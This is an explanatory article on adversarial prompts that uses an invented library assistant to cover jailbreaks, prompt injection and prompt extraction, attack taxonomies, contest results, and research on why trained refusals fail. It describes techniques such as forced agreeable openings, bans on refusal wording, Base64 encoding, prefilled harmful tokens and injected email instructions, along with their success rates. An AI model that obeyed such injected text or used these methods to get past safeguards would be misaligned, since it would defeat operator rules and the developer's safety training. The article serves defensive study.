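# Adversarial Prompts: Inputs Crafted to Push a Language Model Past Its Limits

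## How a language model takes in a prompt, and what limits its answers

An adversarial prompt is text, an image or a file that someone has crafted to find the limits on a language model's answers, or to get an answer or action that those limits forbid. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Businesses also build them into customer service, office software and programming tools, where a model may handle private documents and take actions for the user.

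Three parties have a hand in how such a product behaves. The developer trains the model, the operator builds a product on it, and the user talks to the product. One company can be both developer and operator, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. (OpenAI's own documents use "developer" for an outside business that builds on its models, that is, for the operator.)

The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers. People tend to use the word for only the text they typed, but that text may be a few lines in a sequence of several thousand words, most of which they never see.

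### Tokens and next-token prediction

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and swaps every token for a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model takes the sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, … xₜ and computes the probability of each vocabulary entry being the next token, xₜ₊₁. After "The library opens at", the token "nine" might get a high probability and "purple" almost none. The software around the model picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds, and a special end token stops the process.

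The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues any text plausibly, so it may well follow a question with three more questions. Further training on conversations turns it into a chat model that answers, but it still works by continuing a sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, treats this as the key to understanding chat models.

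That sequence is the model's context, and its maximum length is the context window. The model keeps nothing from one answer to the next by itself, so the software resends the earlier turns each time. Long conversations eventually exceed the window. ChatGPT then shortens the history, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, according to the October edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025). The user may not know which parts remain in the context.

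### One sequence from many sources

Before the model runs, the product's software holds a list of messages. In OpenAI's scheme, each message has one of five roles: system (text from OpenAI), developer (text from the operator), user, assistant (the model's earlier output) and tool (the result of a program the model called, such as a web search). Many other formats have no developer role and put the operator's text under "system". The operator's standing instructions, which come before the user's messages, are usually called the system prompt.

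A chat template then joins the list of messages into a single sequence, with role markers to show where each message starts and which role it belongs to. The markers are usually special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure and no linguistic content. The sequence typically ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates the reply by repeatedly predicting the next token.

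Developers have not settled on one format. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that different model families mark the same role with entirely different special tokens. *HobbyLM* (2026), a report on a family of small low-budget models, describes markers made of ordinary text that any user could type, such as "USER:". Some templates also add their own text. According to *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the template for a research model called Dream-7B inserts a default system message telling the model that it is a helpful assistant.

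Text from third parties has no fixed place either. Many products look up documents relevant to a question and paste them into the context. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) puts these documents in the system prompt, but notes that the user message would have worked too. Tool results can go under a tool label, but *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), which proposes a notation for such layouts, also lists them as possible contents of a user message. So a stranger's web page can reach the model under the same label as the operator's rules or the user's question, depending on how developers wrote the software.

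Take an invented case. A public library runs an assistant on its website. The library has told it to discuss library matters only. Whoever set it up also pasted in a page of staff notes, which includes the code for the staff door. The assistant can read emails sent to the library. A visitor has asked about Saturday opening hours and now wants to know whether her email about the reading group arrived. Just before the model answers, its full context looks like this, from top to bottom:

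| Label | Who supplied the text | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| System | The library, as operator | The rule to discuss library matters only; staff notes with the door code, 4152, and an order to keep it private; a description of the tool that opens emails |
| User | The visitor | Her earlier question about Saturday hours |
| Assistant | The model | Its earlier reply |
| User | The visitor | Her new question about the email |
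| User (added text) | The library's software | The reading group's page from the library website |
| Assistant | The model | A request to open the email |
| Tool | Whoever wrote the email | The text of the email |
| Assistant | Nobody yet | Empty; the answer starts here |

The visitor sees only her questions and the replies, but the door code is part of the input for every token the model produces, including those in its answer about Saturday hours.

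The labels do not strictly separate these parts from one another. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. A programmer can make a database treat a piece of input strictly as data, so that it can never run as a command. A language model has no such separation inside it, he writes, and "there is only ever 'next token'". Role markers are more tokens in the sequence, and their influence comes from training.

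In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured which role a language model assigns to each token in a conversation. They used probes, small classifiers that estimate the role from the model's internal activity. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in different role markers, so the probes could learn only from the markers. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. With the correct markers, the reasoning passages scored 85% on average as "the model's own reasoning". With all markers removed, they scored 83%. When the researchers marked the entire conversation as user text, the passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The model seems to identify who is speaking largely by how the text sounds. These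 scores come from one conversation in one model, though the paper reports similar results for other roles and models.

### Four sources of a response boundary

A response boundary separates what a model or product is meant to say or do from what it is not. For the library's assistant, this boundary comes from the developer's safety training, the library's instructions, any screens around the model, and the permissions on its email tool. Safety training and instructions work through learned tendencies that make some answers more likely and others less. Ordinary software enforces the permissions. Software also does the blocking in a screen, but it often relies on a learned judgement about what to block.

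#### Safety training

Developers teach a model to refuse in much the same way as they teach it everything else about conversation, starting with examples that pair an instruction with a good response. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) credits early work on such pairs with showing that training on them makes a model better at following its developer's policies and doing what users want. For safety, some pairs match a harmful request with a response that declines it.

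The model is then trained on feedback, usually through reinforcement learning. It writes several responses to the same prompt, the responses are scored, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores may come from a second model that has learned to predict which responses people prefer. In a variant called constitutional AI, a model judges the responses against a written list of principles. After enough rounds, a polite refusal becomes the most likely continuation of text that resembles the harmful requests in training. The model still produces that refusal by predicting one token after another, not by checking a list of forbidden topics.

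Users can unlock some of the behavior that training discourages. OpenAI's Model Spec has a small set of root rules that no operator or user can lift, mostly prohibitions on things like contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm. People can change the defaults that rank below these rules. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the default against swearing. The limits that apply to a user therefore depend partly on the conversation, and the model has to infer them from the same token sequence as everything else.

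OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, in part because no training process can cover every situation that comes up in real use.

#### The operator's instructions

The library's rule about library matters is a sentence in the context. It has force only because developers train models to give some parts of the context priority over others. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, set out the ordering as system, then developer, then user, then tool, and give an exact rule for conflicts. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses. Go down the roles in order of priority, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the i-th role's instructions allow. Then:

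- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response satisfies both;
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise, which means that the model ignores the lower-priority instruction.

If the visitor asks for opening hours in Welsh, the model should honour her request, because many responses are both in Welsh and about the library. If she asks for the door code, the model should not follow her request, because no response can both reveal the code and keep it private. Text inside the email has even less authority than her requests. OpenAI gives tool results and quoted text no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some.

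A model has to learn from examples to follow higher-priority instructions over lower-priority ones. Guo and colleagues wrote tasks in which a short program can check whether the model followed a high-priority instruction, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model, without safety guardrails, then wrote lower-priority messages designed to make the first one break the instruction, tested them, and revised them using the results. Reinforcement learning rewarded the first model for following the instruction. The model could have scored well by refusing whenever a password came up, so the researchers included tasks where the password was explicitly not confidential and a refusal counted as a failure. They left out attempts to persuade a model to break its safety rules, because no simple program can grade those objectively.

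They applied this training to GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. Across 16 tests, the average rate at which it followed the higher-priority instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, the rate rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Graders preferred the model's ordinary chat answers to those of an older OpenAI model only slightly less often than before. The trained model still failed about one time in eight against people who adapted their attacks. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) traces such failures to models internally giving the user's request more weight than the privileged instruction.

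#### Screens outside the model

A screen is a filter or classifier that checks a prompt or an answer and may block it. It is part of the product around the model and operates regardless of whether the model would answer. OpenAI lists monitoring and policy enforcement among its product layers outside the model.

The simplest screen is a text match. The library's software could hold back any answer that contains the digits 4152. This rule always catches those digits but misses the same code spelled out in words. David C is wary of input filters that look for known attack phrases, because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. A classifier, a model trained to sort texts into acceptable and unacceptable, handles rewording better, but it relies on learned tendencies and makes errors of its own. Ordinary code then blocks whatever the classifier labels unacceptable.

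#### The permissions of tools

A language model only produces tokens. When the library's assistant opens an email, the model writes a request that names the tool, and a separate program carries it out. The program can reject any request. After carrying one out, it adds the result to the context as a new message, and the model runs again. A model that can use tools this way is called an agent.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, shows how this works in a real product. Users write rules that allow an action, forbid it, or make the program ask before taking it. The program checks the prohibitions first, and if one forbids a whole tool, it removes that tool from the model's context. Anthropic states that the program, not the model, enforces these rules. Instructions in the prompt affect what Claude tries to do but not what the program allows.

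Software enforcement is only as reliable as the rule it applies, though. Many Claude Code rules match the text of a command, so a slightly different form of the same command can get past them. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary and directs readers to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with fixed limits on files and network access. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, the operating system enforces the sandbox regardless of what the command attempts. However, the sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, not the separate tool that Claude Code uses to read files.

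David C thinks designers should put most of their effort into limits of this kind, which do not depend on a language model's judgement. He likes a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Anyone can email the library, so while the assistant has a stranger's email in its context, it should have no tool that the library wouldn't give a stranger. If its only tool opens messages in the public inbox, no email can make it delete a loan record or unlock a door.

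Permissions limit the model's actions, but they don't protect the door code. The code is already in the context, so the model can write it in a reply without calling any tool. The only safeguards are the model's trained obedience to one line of the system prompt and any screen the library has added.

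## What makes a prompt adversarial

The word "adversarial" comes from research on image classifiers, where it has an exact meaning. Let f be a program that assigns a label to any image, and let x be an image that f correctly labels y. An adversarial example is another image x′ for which

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The left-hand condition limits how much the pixel values may change, and researchers choose ε small enough that a person sees no difference. The picture therefore still shows the same thing, so y is still the right label and any other label is a mistake, regardless of who made the image or why.

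Neither condition carries over to text. Deleting "not" from "do not open the door" reverses the meaning, while translating the sentence into Welsh changes nearly every character and preserves it. So limiting the number of edits can't guarantee that the right answer stays the same. People also write most adversarial prompts from scratch, which leaves no original to measure edits from. Nor is there a single correct answer to serve as the label y. The library's assistant can answer a question about Saturday hours acceptably in thousands of ways, so the closest equivalent to y is a set of acceptable responses, and people have to decide what belongs in it.

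Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection (the title is short for "systematization of knowledge"), state the attacker's problem with no distance and no label. The attacker looks for the text x that maximises

Pr[J(R, O) = true], over all x in Vᵏ.

Here Vᵏ is the set of all sequences of k tokens from the vocabulary V, R is the model's response with x in its context, and O is what the attacker wants. J is a judge that decides whether R achieves O in violation of the rules in force. The only limit on x is its length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens, so nobody can list all the adversarial ones. The hard part is defining J, which needs a policy to judge against.

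### Intent, effect or form

People who call a prompt adversarial may be going by what the sender wants, what the model does, or what the text looks like. Four invented messages to the library's assistant show how far these come apart:

- A tester, whom the library pays to look for weaknesses, poses as the director and gets the door code. She reports it the same day.
- A curious visitor asks how staff get in on Sundays, and the assistant replies with the code.
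- A thief poses as the director, in the same words as the tester, and the assistant refuses.
- A student asks for a real paper about a contest in tricking language models, *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* by Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023).

| Case | Adversarial by malicious intent? | By effect? | By form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | No | Yes | Yes |
| Curious visitor | No | Yes | No |
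| Thief | Yes | No | Yes |
| Student | No | No | Yes, to a crude filter |

The three definitions don't agree on a single case.

Using malicious intent as the test would separate the tester from the thief, even though they sent identical text and the library needs to study both. Intent is also hard to observe. In *Updating HiddenLayer’s APE Taxonomy*, a revision of a security company's catalogue of adversarial prompts, Lu (2026) notes that analysts see only the prompts and what the system does, so they have to infer the aim unless the attacker tells them.

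Defining adversarial prompts by their effect excludes failed attacks, which are most of the data. Damianakis and Psounis collected the submissions to two public attack contests and found that only about 2% achieved their objective. The rest would not count as adversarial, even though contestants wrote them as attacks. The same prompt could also count as adversarial in one run and not in the next, because models choose tokens partly at random. Schulhoff and colleagues found at least 6,000 prompts in their data that work only some of the time.

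Defining adversarial prompts by their form is attractive because a program can check form. But *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering* (Parker, Simpson and Lu, 2025), which presented the first version of HiddenLayer's catalogue, concedes that harmless prompts may match the catalogue's categories and that malicious ones may use no special technique. A year later the company dropped the entry for "zero-shot prompting" (asking without giving examples) because it overlapped with ordinary use. An attack can also look like ordinary text. In the contest that the student was reading about, several teams got a model to reveal a hidden key with a two-token input that contained no command and looked like the label on a blank form field.

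### A definition relative to a policy

A workable definition depends on the sender's aim but doesn't require malice. Suppose a deployment has a policy that assigns to each context c a set P(c) of permitted responses and actions. A prompt is adversarial relative to that policy if someone crafted or chose it to get a response or action outside P(c), or to learn the limits of P(c) from the model's refusals.

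The tester and the thief meet this definition, but the curious visitor and the student do not. The visitor's question did cross the boundary, but that was a fault in the product rather than an attack. The library should fix it just as urgently. Program-generated text can also count, since the person who runs the program supplies the aim.

The same words can be adversarial in one deployment and ordinary in another because P depends on the deployment. "What is the code for the staff door?" is a routine question on an assistant that only staff can use. On the public website, it is adversarial if the sender knows the code is private and hopes the assistant will reveal it. An instruction to disregard everything above may be an attack on an operator's rules, or it may come from a user of a plain chatbot who has changed her mind about an earlier request. For Lu, too, whether an output is a violation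 depends on the policy the system is supposed to enforce. Some limits, such as the root rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, hardly vary between deployments.

This definition has two problems. First, it still depends on a fact about the sender, so researchers can use it to decide which prompts to count as adversarial, but it doesn't explain how a screen could recognise them. Second, real policies have gaps. The library's rule about "library matters" doesn't settle whether the assistant may recommend a café near the library, and when a policy doesn't cover a case, there may be no fact about whether a prompt is meant to get a response outside the policy.

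### Probing the boundary and exceeding it

Getting the door code exceeds the boundary. Probing comes earlier, when a sender tries different requests to see which ones the model refuses. Suppose the thief asks about the alarm, the staff rota and the door, and the assistant replies that it can't share the door code. He has obtained nothing forbidden, but he now knows that a code exists and that the assistant probably has it. A visitor who openly asks what the assistant can help with also learns about the boundary, but her question isn't adversarial because the library is happy to answer it.

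HackAPrompt, the 2023 contest, recorded both activities. Contestants could try out prompts in a playground and then enter the ones they wanted scored. Schulhoff and colleagues report:

| | Prompts | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 560,161 | 43,295 | 7.7% |
| Scored entries | 41,596 | 34,641 | 83.2% |

Contestants made about 13 playground attempts for every success. They entered prompts that had already worked, so the jump to an 83.2% success rate among entries doesn't show that they became ten times better at attacking. The playground data is anonymous, so nobody can trace one person's attempts from first refusal to final success.

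In LLMail-Inject, a later contest, contestants sent emails to a simulated assistant and revised them in response to its defences. Damianakis and Psounis compared a sample of 4,000 attack texts from this contest with 4,663 from other collections, mostly benchmarks. Contestants disguised their wording in 69% of their texts, against 5% in the other collections, and imitated a trusted format, such as a system message, in 76%, against 35%. Adapting to the defences is a likely reason for these differences, but the setting may also have contributed, because the contest involved only email and the other collections cover many settings. Either way, testing only against the benchmark texts would prepare a defender for the wrong mix of attacks.

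### Jailbreak, prompt injection and prompt extraction

Three names cover most adversarial prompts, and they differ in who writes the text, whose rules it breaks and what the writer gains.

| | Who writes it | Whose rules it breaks | What the writer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The developer's safety rules | Content or help that the developer trained the model to refuse |
| Prompt injection | The user (direct), or a third party whose text the model reads (indirect) | The operator's or the user's instructions | Control over what the model does |
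| Prompt extraction | Usually the user | The operator's wish to keep part of the context private | The system prompt or other hidden text |

At the library, a visitor attempts a jailbreak when she asks the assistant for instructions for making a dangerous chemical and presents the request as a scene in a novel. She attempts a direct injection when she tells the assistant that its rule about library matters no longer applies and asks it to do her geography homework. In an indirect injection, a stranger puts a line in an email that orders the assistant to announce that the reading group has closed. The next visitor who asks about that email may get false news, though she did nothing wrong. The thief who wants the door code is attempting an extraction.

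These categories overlap because extraction is defined by what the attacker is after and injection by how the attack works. The thief could get the code by overriding the library's instruction to keep it private, and his message would then be both extraction and injection. The novelist's request breaks both the developer's rules and the library's. An email could also order the assistant to print the code, but the reply would go to whichever visitor was asking. Since this assistant has only one tool, the stranger who sent the email would gain nothing.

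#### Where usage conflicts

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, argued in a 2024 blog post that it differs from jailbreaking. In his usage, injection requires an application that joins a trusted prompt to untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model. Damianakis and Psounis make nearly the same distinction and add that the two categories overlap, but neither contains the other. For example, making a support bot recommend a competitor is an injection that breaks no safety rule. Talking a model into producing forbidden content when no operator has given it instructions is a jailbreak but not an injection. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* also treats them as distinct techniques, though each can help the other.

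Others treat one as a type of the other. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, calls jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection" in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. Schulhoff and colleagues also define jailbreaking as a strict subset of injection. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) come close to the reverse in *SoK*, a separate survey with the same abbreviated title. They define a jailbreak prompt as one that attempts to violate a model's guardrails, which include system messages, or the order of priority among instructions. That covers much of what Willison would call injection.

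Some researchers also call extraction jailbreaking. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) describe a jailbreaking exercise in which 48 students had tasks that included getting a model to reveal a hidden word and pieces of its system prompt. They also call HackAPrompt a jailbreaking competition, although its contestants tried to get a harmless phrase or a hidden key.

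The US standards institute NIST wanted to give the field a common language, and NIST (2025) largely avoids the dispute by sorting attacks by objective. The networking company Cisco summarizes the categories for generative AI as attacks on availability, integrity or privacy, and attacks that enable misuse. Under this scheme, extraction is a privacy attack, a jailbreak for dangerous instructions counts as misuse, and an injection is classified by what its payload is meant to achieve. HiddenLayer's *About the APE Taxonomy* attributes the confusion to the phrase "prompt injection", which people use for a delivery route, a technique, a model's behavior, an attacker's objective and an impact.

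A success rate for "prompt injection" may include jailbreaks if the researchers follow OWASP's definition and exclude them if they follow Willison's, so two such rates may not measure the same thing.

### What large collections of attacks contain

The HackAPrompt competition is now mostly of historical interest. More than 2,800 people from over 50 countries wrote over 600,000 prompts against three models: GPT-3, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, and FlanT5-XXL. Each of the ten challenges placed the contestant's text inside an application's instructions, such as instructions to translate a sentence into Spanish. The contestant had to make the model print a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key. The organisers built the challenges using what they considered best practice, but contestants solved nine of the ten within a few days. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

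By the definitions above, this was a contest in injection and extraction. It showed that ordinary people could override an operator's written instructions quickly and in many ways, and Schulhoff and colleagues catalogued 29 techniques. The target phrase broke no safety rule, so the results are little evidence of how well the models refused dangerous requests. The results also can't be used to rank the models. Playground success rates were 7% to 8% for all three, but contestants chose which model to attack, and the organisers offered double points for beating ChatGPT and a separate prize for FlanT5-XXL.

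#### The 2026 audit of the attack literature

For *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks took 932 papers from a public database of attack research. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list every attack that works on a model already in use, excluding training-time attacks. Gemini found 6,366 mentions in 863 papers, which the team reduced to 2,521 distinct attacks by merging duplicates. One well-known method appeared under 29 names. When people checked 200 of Gemini's classifications, 92% were right.

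Jailbreaking appears in 712 of the papers and prompt injection in 192, with some papers in both groups. Part of that gap comes from the audit's definition of injection as an attack through external data, so an injection that a user types may well count as jailbreaking. The database's inclusion criteria are unpublished, and it contained only 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers that the team looked for from an independent survey. The techniques in the missing papers appear elsewhere in the collection, so the list of attacks is probably more complete than the paper counts. Researchers' interests are also shifting. Attacks on safety training fell from 92% of distinct attacks in late 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, while attacks that hijack a system or its tools rose from 5% to 16%.

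The team then asked which attacks the public benchmarks test. It drew a grid with four attacker targets (getting past safety training, hijacking the system or its tools, stealing information, disrupting the service) and six techniques, each defined by the defence it gets around. Of the 24 cells, six benchmarks cover at most six:

- HarmBench covers four cells, two of them only in part, and all four concern harmful output.
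- InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents, cover the same two cells: hijacking and information theft through indirect injection.
- AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add no new cells.

No benchmark in the audit tests attacks that disrupt the service, such as prompts that run up an operator's bill, although one published attack made a model use 46 times as many tokens. None tests attacks on a model's internal workings either.

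Benchmarks cover only six of the 24 cells, but the gap may be less serious than that count suggests. Those six contain about 80% of the attack types in the team's taxonomy, because benchmark designers and researchers have concentrated on the same things. Iyer and colleagues object that the 80% figure measures research attention, not danger. That is fair, but counting every cell equally is no better as a measure of danger. The grid is also imprecise. One of the six covered cells, information theft through indirect injection, contains no attack type in the team's taxonomy, even though two benchmarks test it.

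A different method supports the finding of narrow coverage. Damianakis and Psounis sorted attack texts into six classes by how the attacker built them, and found two of the six in InjecAgent and four in AgentDojo. Neither benchmark had a text that puts the model in a fictional role or situation. A good score on either benchmark is therefore evidence about only a few kinds of injection, and weak evidence that a product resists injection in general.

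### How the 2025 and 2026 taxonomies divide the field

The taxonomies from these two years differ mainly in their sorting criteria. Giarrusso and colleagues group jailbreaks into seven families by the mechanism that gets past the safeguards, such as impersonation, persuasion or obfuscation. Hong and colleagues keep three linked lists, of attacks, defences and model weaknesses, and allow an attack to have several labels.

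HiddenLayer separated technique from objective in 2025, but listed nine objectives without grouping them. In the 2026 revision, Lu acknowledges that the entries weren't all the same kind of thing. "Filter evasion", for instance, is a step toward an attacker's goal. The new version groups objectives under confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three traditional headings of computer security.

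OWASP (2026) ranks risks to applications for the people who secure them. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which concerns what an AI system has the power to do. "Hidden context exposure" has its own entry lower on the list.

The newest scheme is PIAtlas, which Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026. They hold the attacker's request fixed and ask what else he could change in the text to make the model comply. They identify six things: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how legible it is to an inspector, the reason given for complying, the situation described, and the required form of the answer. Each is a class, and the six classes are divided into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

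The thief's message, in which he claims to be the director and asks for the door code, shows the differences. It would go roughly here:

| Taxonomy | Sorts by | Place of the thief's message |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2025 | Attacker's objective | Privacy |
| Giarrusso and colleagues, 2025 | Mechanism | Privilege escalation, or persuasion by authority |
| Iyer and colleagues, 2026 | Target and defence bypassed | Information theft by persuasion |
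| HiddenLayer, 2026 | Technique, with objective kept separate | Pretexting; confidentiality |
| OWASP, 2026 | Risk to the application | Prompt injection; hidden context exposure if it works |
| Damianakis and Psounis, 2026 | How the text is built | Plain command with social engineering |

These labels are compatible but suit different jobs. A library deciding what to protect needs to know the attack's objective, while someone writing test prompts needs to know how the text works. A single label of either kind loses information. In PIAtlas's collection of benchmark texts, the median attack combines two classes and three techniques.

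Damianakis and Psounis checked whether six classes were enough by reviewing 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes. They matched 779 to at least one class, attributed the other 709 to other ways of sorting, and found none that needed a seventh class. The result is encouraging, but the check wasn't independent, since the people who designed the classes also decided what fell outside them. PIAtlas also deliberately ignores how a text reaches the model. Its creators applied it to thirteen publicly disclosed attacks and concluded that the delivery was decisive in many of them, for example when an instruction was hidden in a part of a page that people don't see.

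## Why trained refusals give way

Taxonomies sort attacks by how people build them or what they hope to gain, but don't explain why a model that refuses a request in one wording will answer it in another.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse to explain card tricks. The model learned from hundreds of such explanations in pre-training, and safety training didn't erase that knowledge. It only made the model more likely to refuse than to explain. A jailbreak makes the refusal unlikely again, and researchers have proposed several reasons why this is often easy.

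### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) starts from the fact that developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker looks for a prompt where the safe response, refusing, would conflict with predicting text and following instructions.

An attacker can ask the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model tends to comply because this request looks harmless, and instruction training taught it to follow harmless requests. Once the phrase is in the context, pre-training makes the model more likely to go on and answer the harmful question, because writers rarely agree enthusiastically and then decline. An attacker can also set style rules that exclude the words models usually use to refuse.

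Wei and colleagues tried both on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own safety testing. For each attack they also ran a version with the key element changed. Converted from their percentages, the number of requests that each model answered was:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1 | 0 |
| Must open with agreement | 7 | 0 |
| Must open with "Hello!" | 2 | 0 |
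| Rules against refusal wording | 8 | 5 |
| The same rules, reversed | 0 | 0 |

The altered versions worked less well, which supports the proposed cause. They should have worked about as well if any odd instruction were enough to distract a model. With so few requests, the difference between 7 and 2 could still be luck, but the difference between 8 and 0 is less likely to be.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" argues that larger models won't fix the problem. The training objective for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, rewards good responses but also penalises the model for drifting from its base version and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. A bigger model with the same objective faces the same trade-off. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how often the other goals override safety, and developers can change how much each goal counts.

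### Mismatched generalisation

The other cause Wei and colleagues propose is that safety training covers less than pre-training. Pre-training text contains many languages, codes and formats, while safety training uses a much smaller set of examples. A model can therefore understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse.

The clearest test used Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With both the request and the answer in Base64, GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 requests and Claude v1.3 answered 12. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only one, because it usually failed to understand the encoding. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64 more reliably than it had learned to refuse requests written in it.

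Encoding only the request got three answers from GPT-4 and none from Claude. Encoding only the answer got two from GPT-4 and one from Claude. Encoding both worked far better, which suggests that a model's refusal depends partly on what it has already written. If the half-finished answer is also in an unfamiliar form, less of the context resembles the harmful text from training.

Training a model to resist one kind of attack can leave it open to others, as happened with Claude v1.3. Anthropic had apparently trained it against harmful role play, and every role-play attack failed. The model even refused a harmless request presented as role play. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks tested worked. The models and their success rates are now out of date.

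When a jailbreak works, anyone can attribute it to mismatched generalisation by saying that safety training didn't cover it, but outsiders can't check because developers keep the training data private. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), which builds on their account, still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis.

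A better way to test an explanation is to use it to predict failures in advance. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together because the combination falls outside what safety training covered. It reports that such combinations did succeed. The result fits the explanation, but a combination might also work simply because it applies more pressure.

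### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, asked where in an answer safety training has its effect. They took the chat versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and compared each with its base model. For 330 harmful requests x, they prepared a harmful answer y and measured, at each position k,

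D_KL( π_chat(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ).

Here π is a model's probability distribution over the next token. The KL divergence, D_KL, is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ. In the harmful answers, the divergence between the chat model and the base model was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Safety training had mainly changed how an answer begins, so after a harmful beginning, the chat model's predictions were close to the base model's.

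A model can look safe with only this change. The probability of a whole harmful answer h is

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂h₃… | x, h₁).

If training pushes the first factor to almost zero, the product is almost zero, even if the second factor is close to one. An ordinary safety test would find no problem, because the model chooses its own first token in such a test.

Qi and colleagues then changed the openings directly by starting the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful outputs fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. These models had no safety training, but they had learned how an apology usually continues. Conversely, when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama's chat version produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. Someone running an open model can supply those tokens directly. A chatbot user usually has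 to persuade the model to write them, and asking for a cheerful opening can do that.

Ordinary training naturally produces shallow refusal, which depends on the first few words of the response. People who write example answers don't begin a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises the harmful text that would follow.

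To test whether the shallowness caused the weakness, Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat further training on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in harmless requests to preserve ordinary behavior. Attack success rates changed as follows:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
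| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Automatically optimised suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness dropped only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The experiment is better evidence of a cause than the divergence measurements alone, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the attacks became weaker. That cause doesn't explain everything, though, since optimised suffixes still worked about half as often as before.

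Later work suggests that refusals are shallow because of how developers usually train them, and that other training can deepen them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with a standard one that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, measuring how strongly each suppresses unsafe text at every token position. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the staged method.

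A model may also detect harm deep into an answer without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when the special tokens that normally open an assistant's turn appear in the middle of a response, the model's internal activity at those tokens separates harmful answers from harmless ones. The separation improves as the answer gets longer, but the signal is much weaker at the answer's ordinary tokens.

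### A direction for refusal

As a model processes a token, each layer updates a long list of numbers called an activation. An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so researchers can look for a direction in that space corresponding to some behavior.

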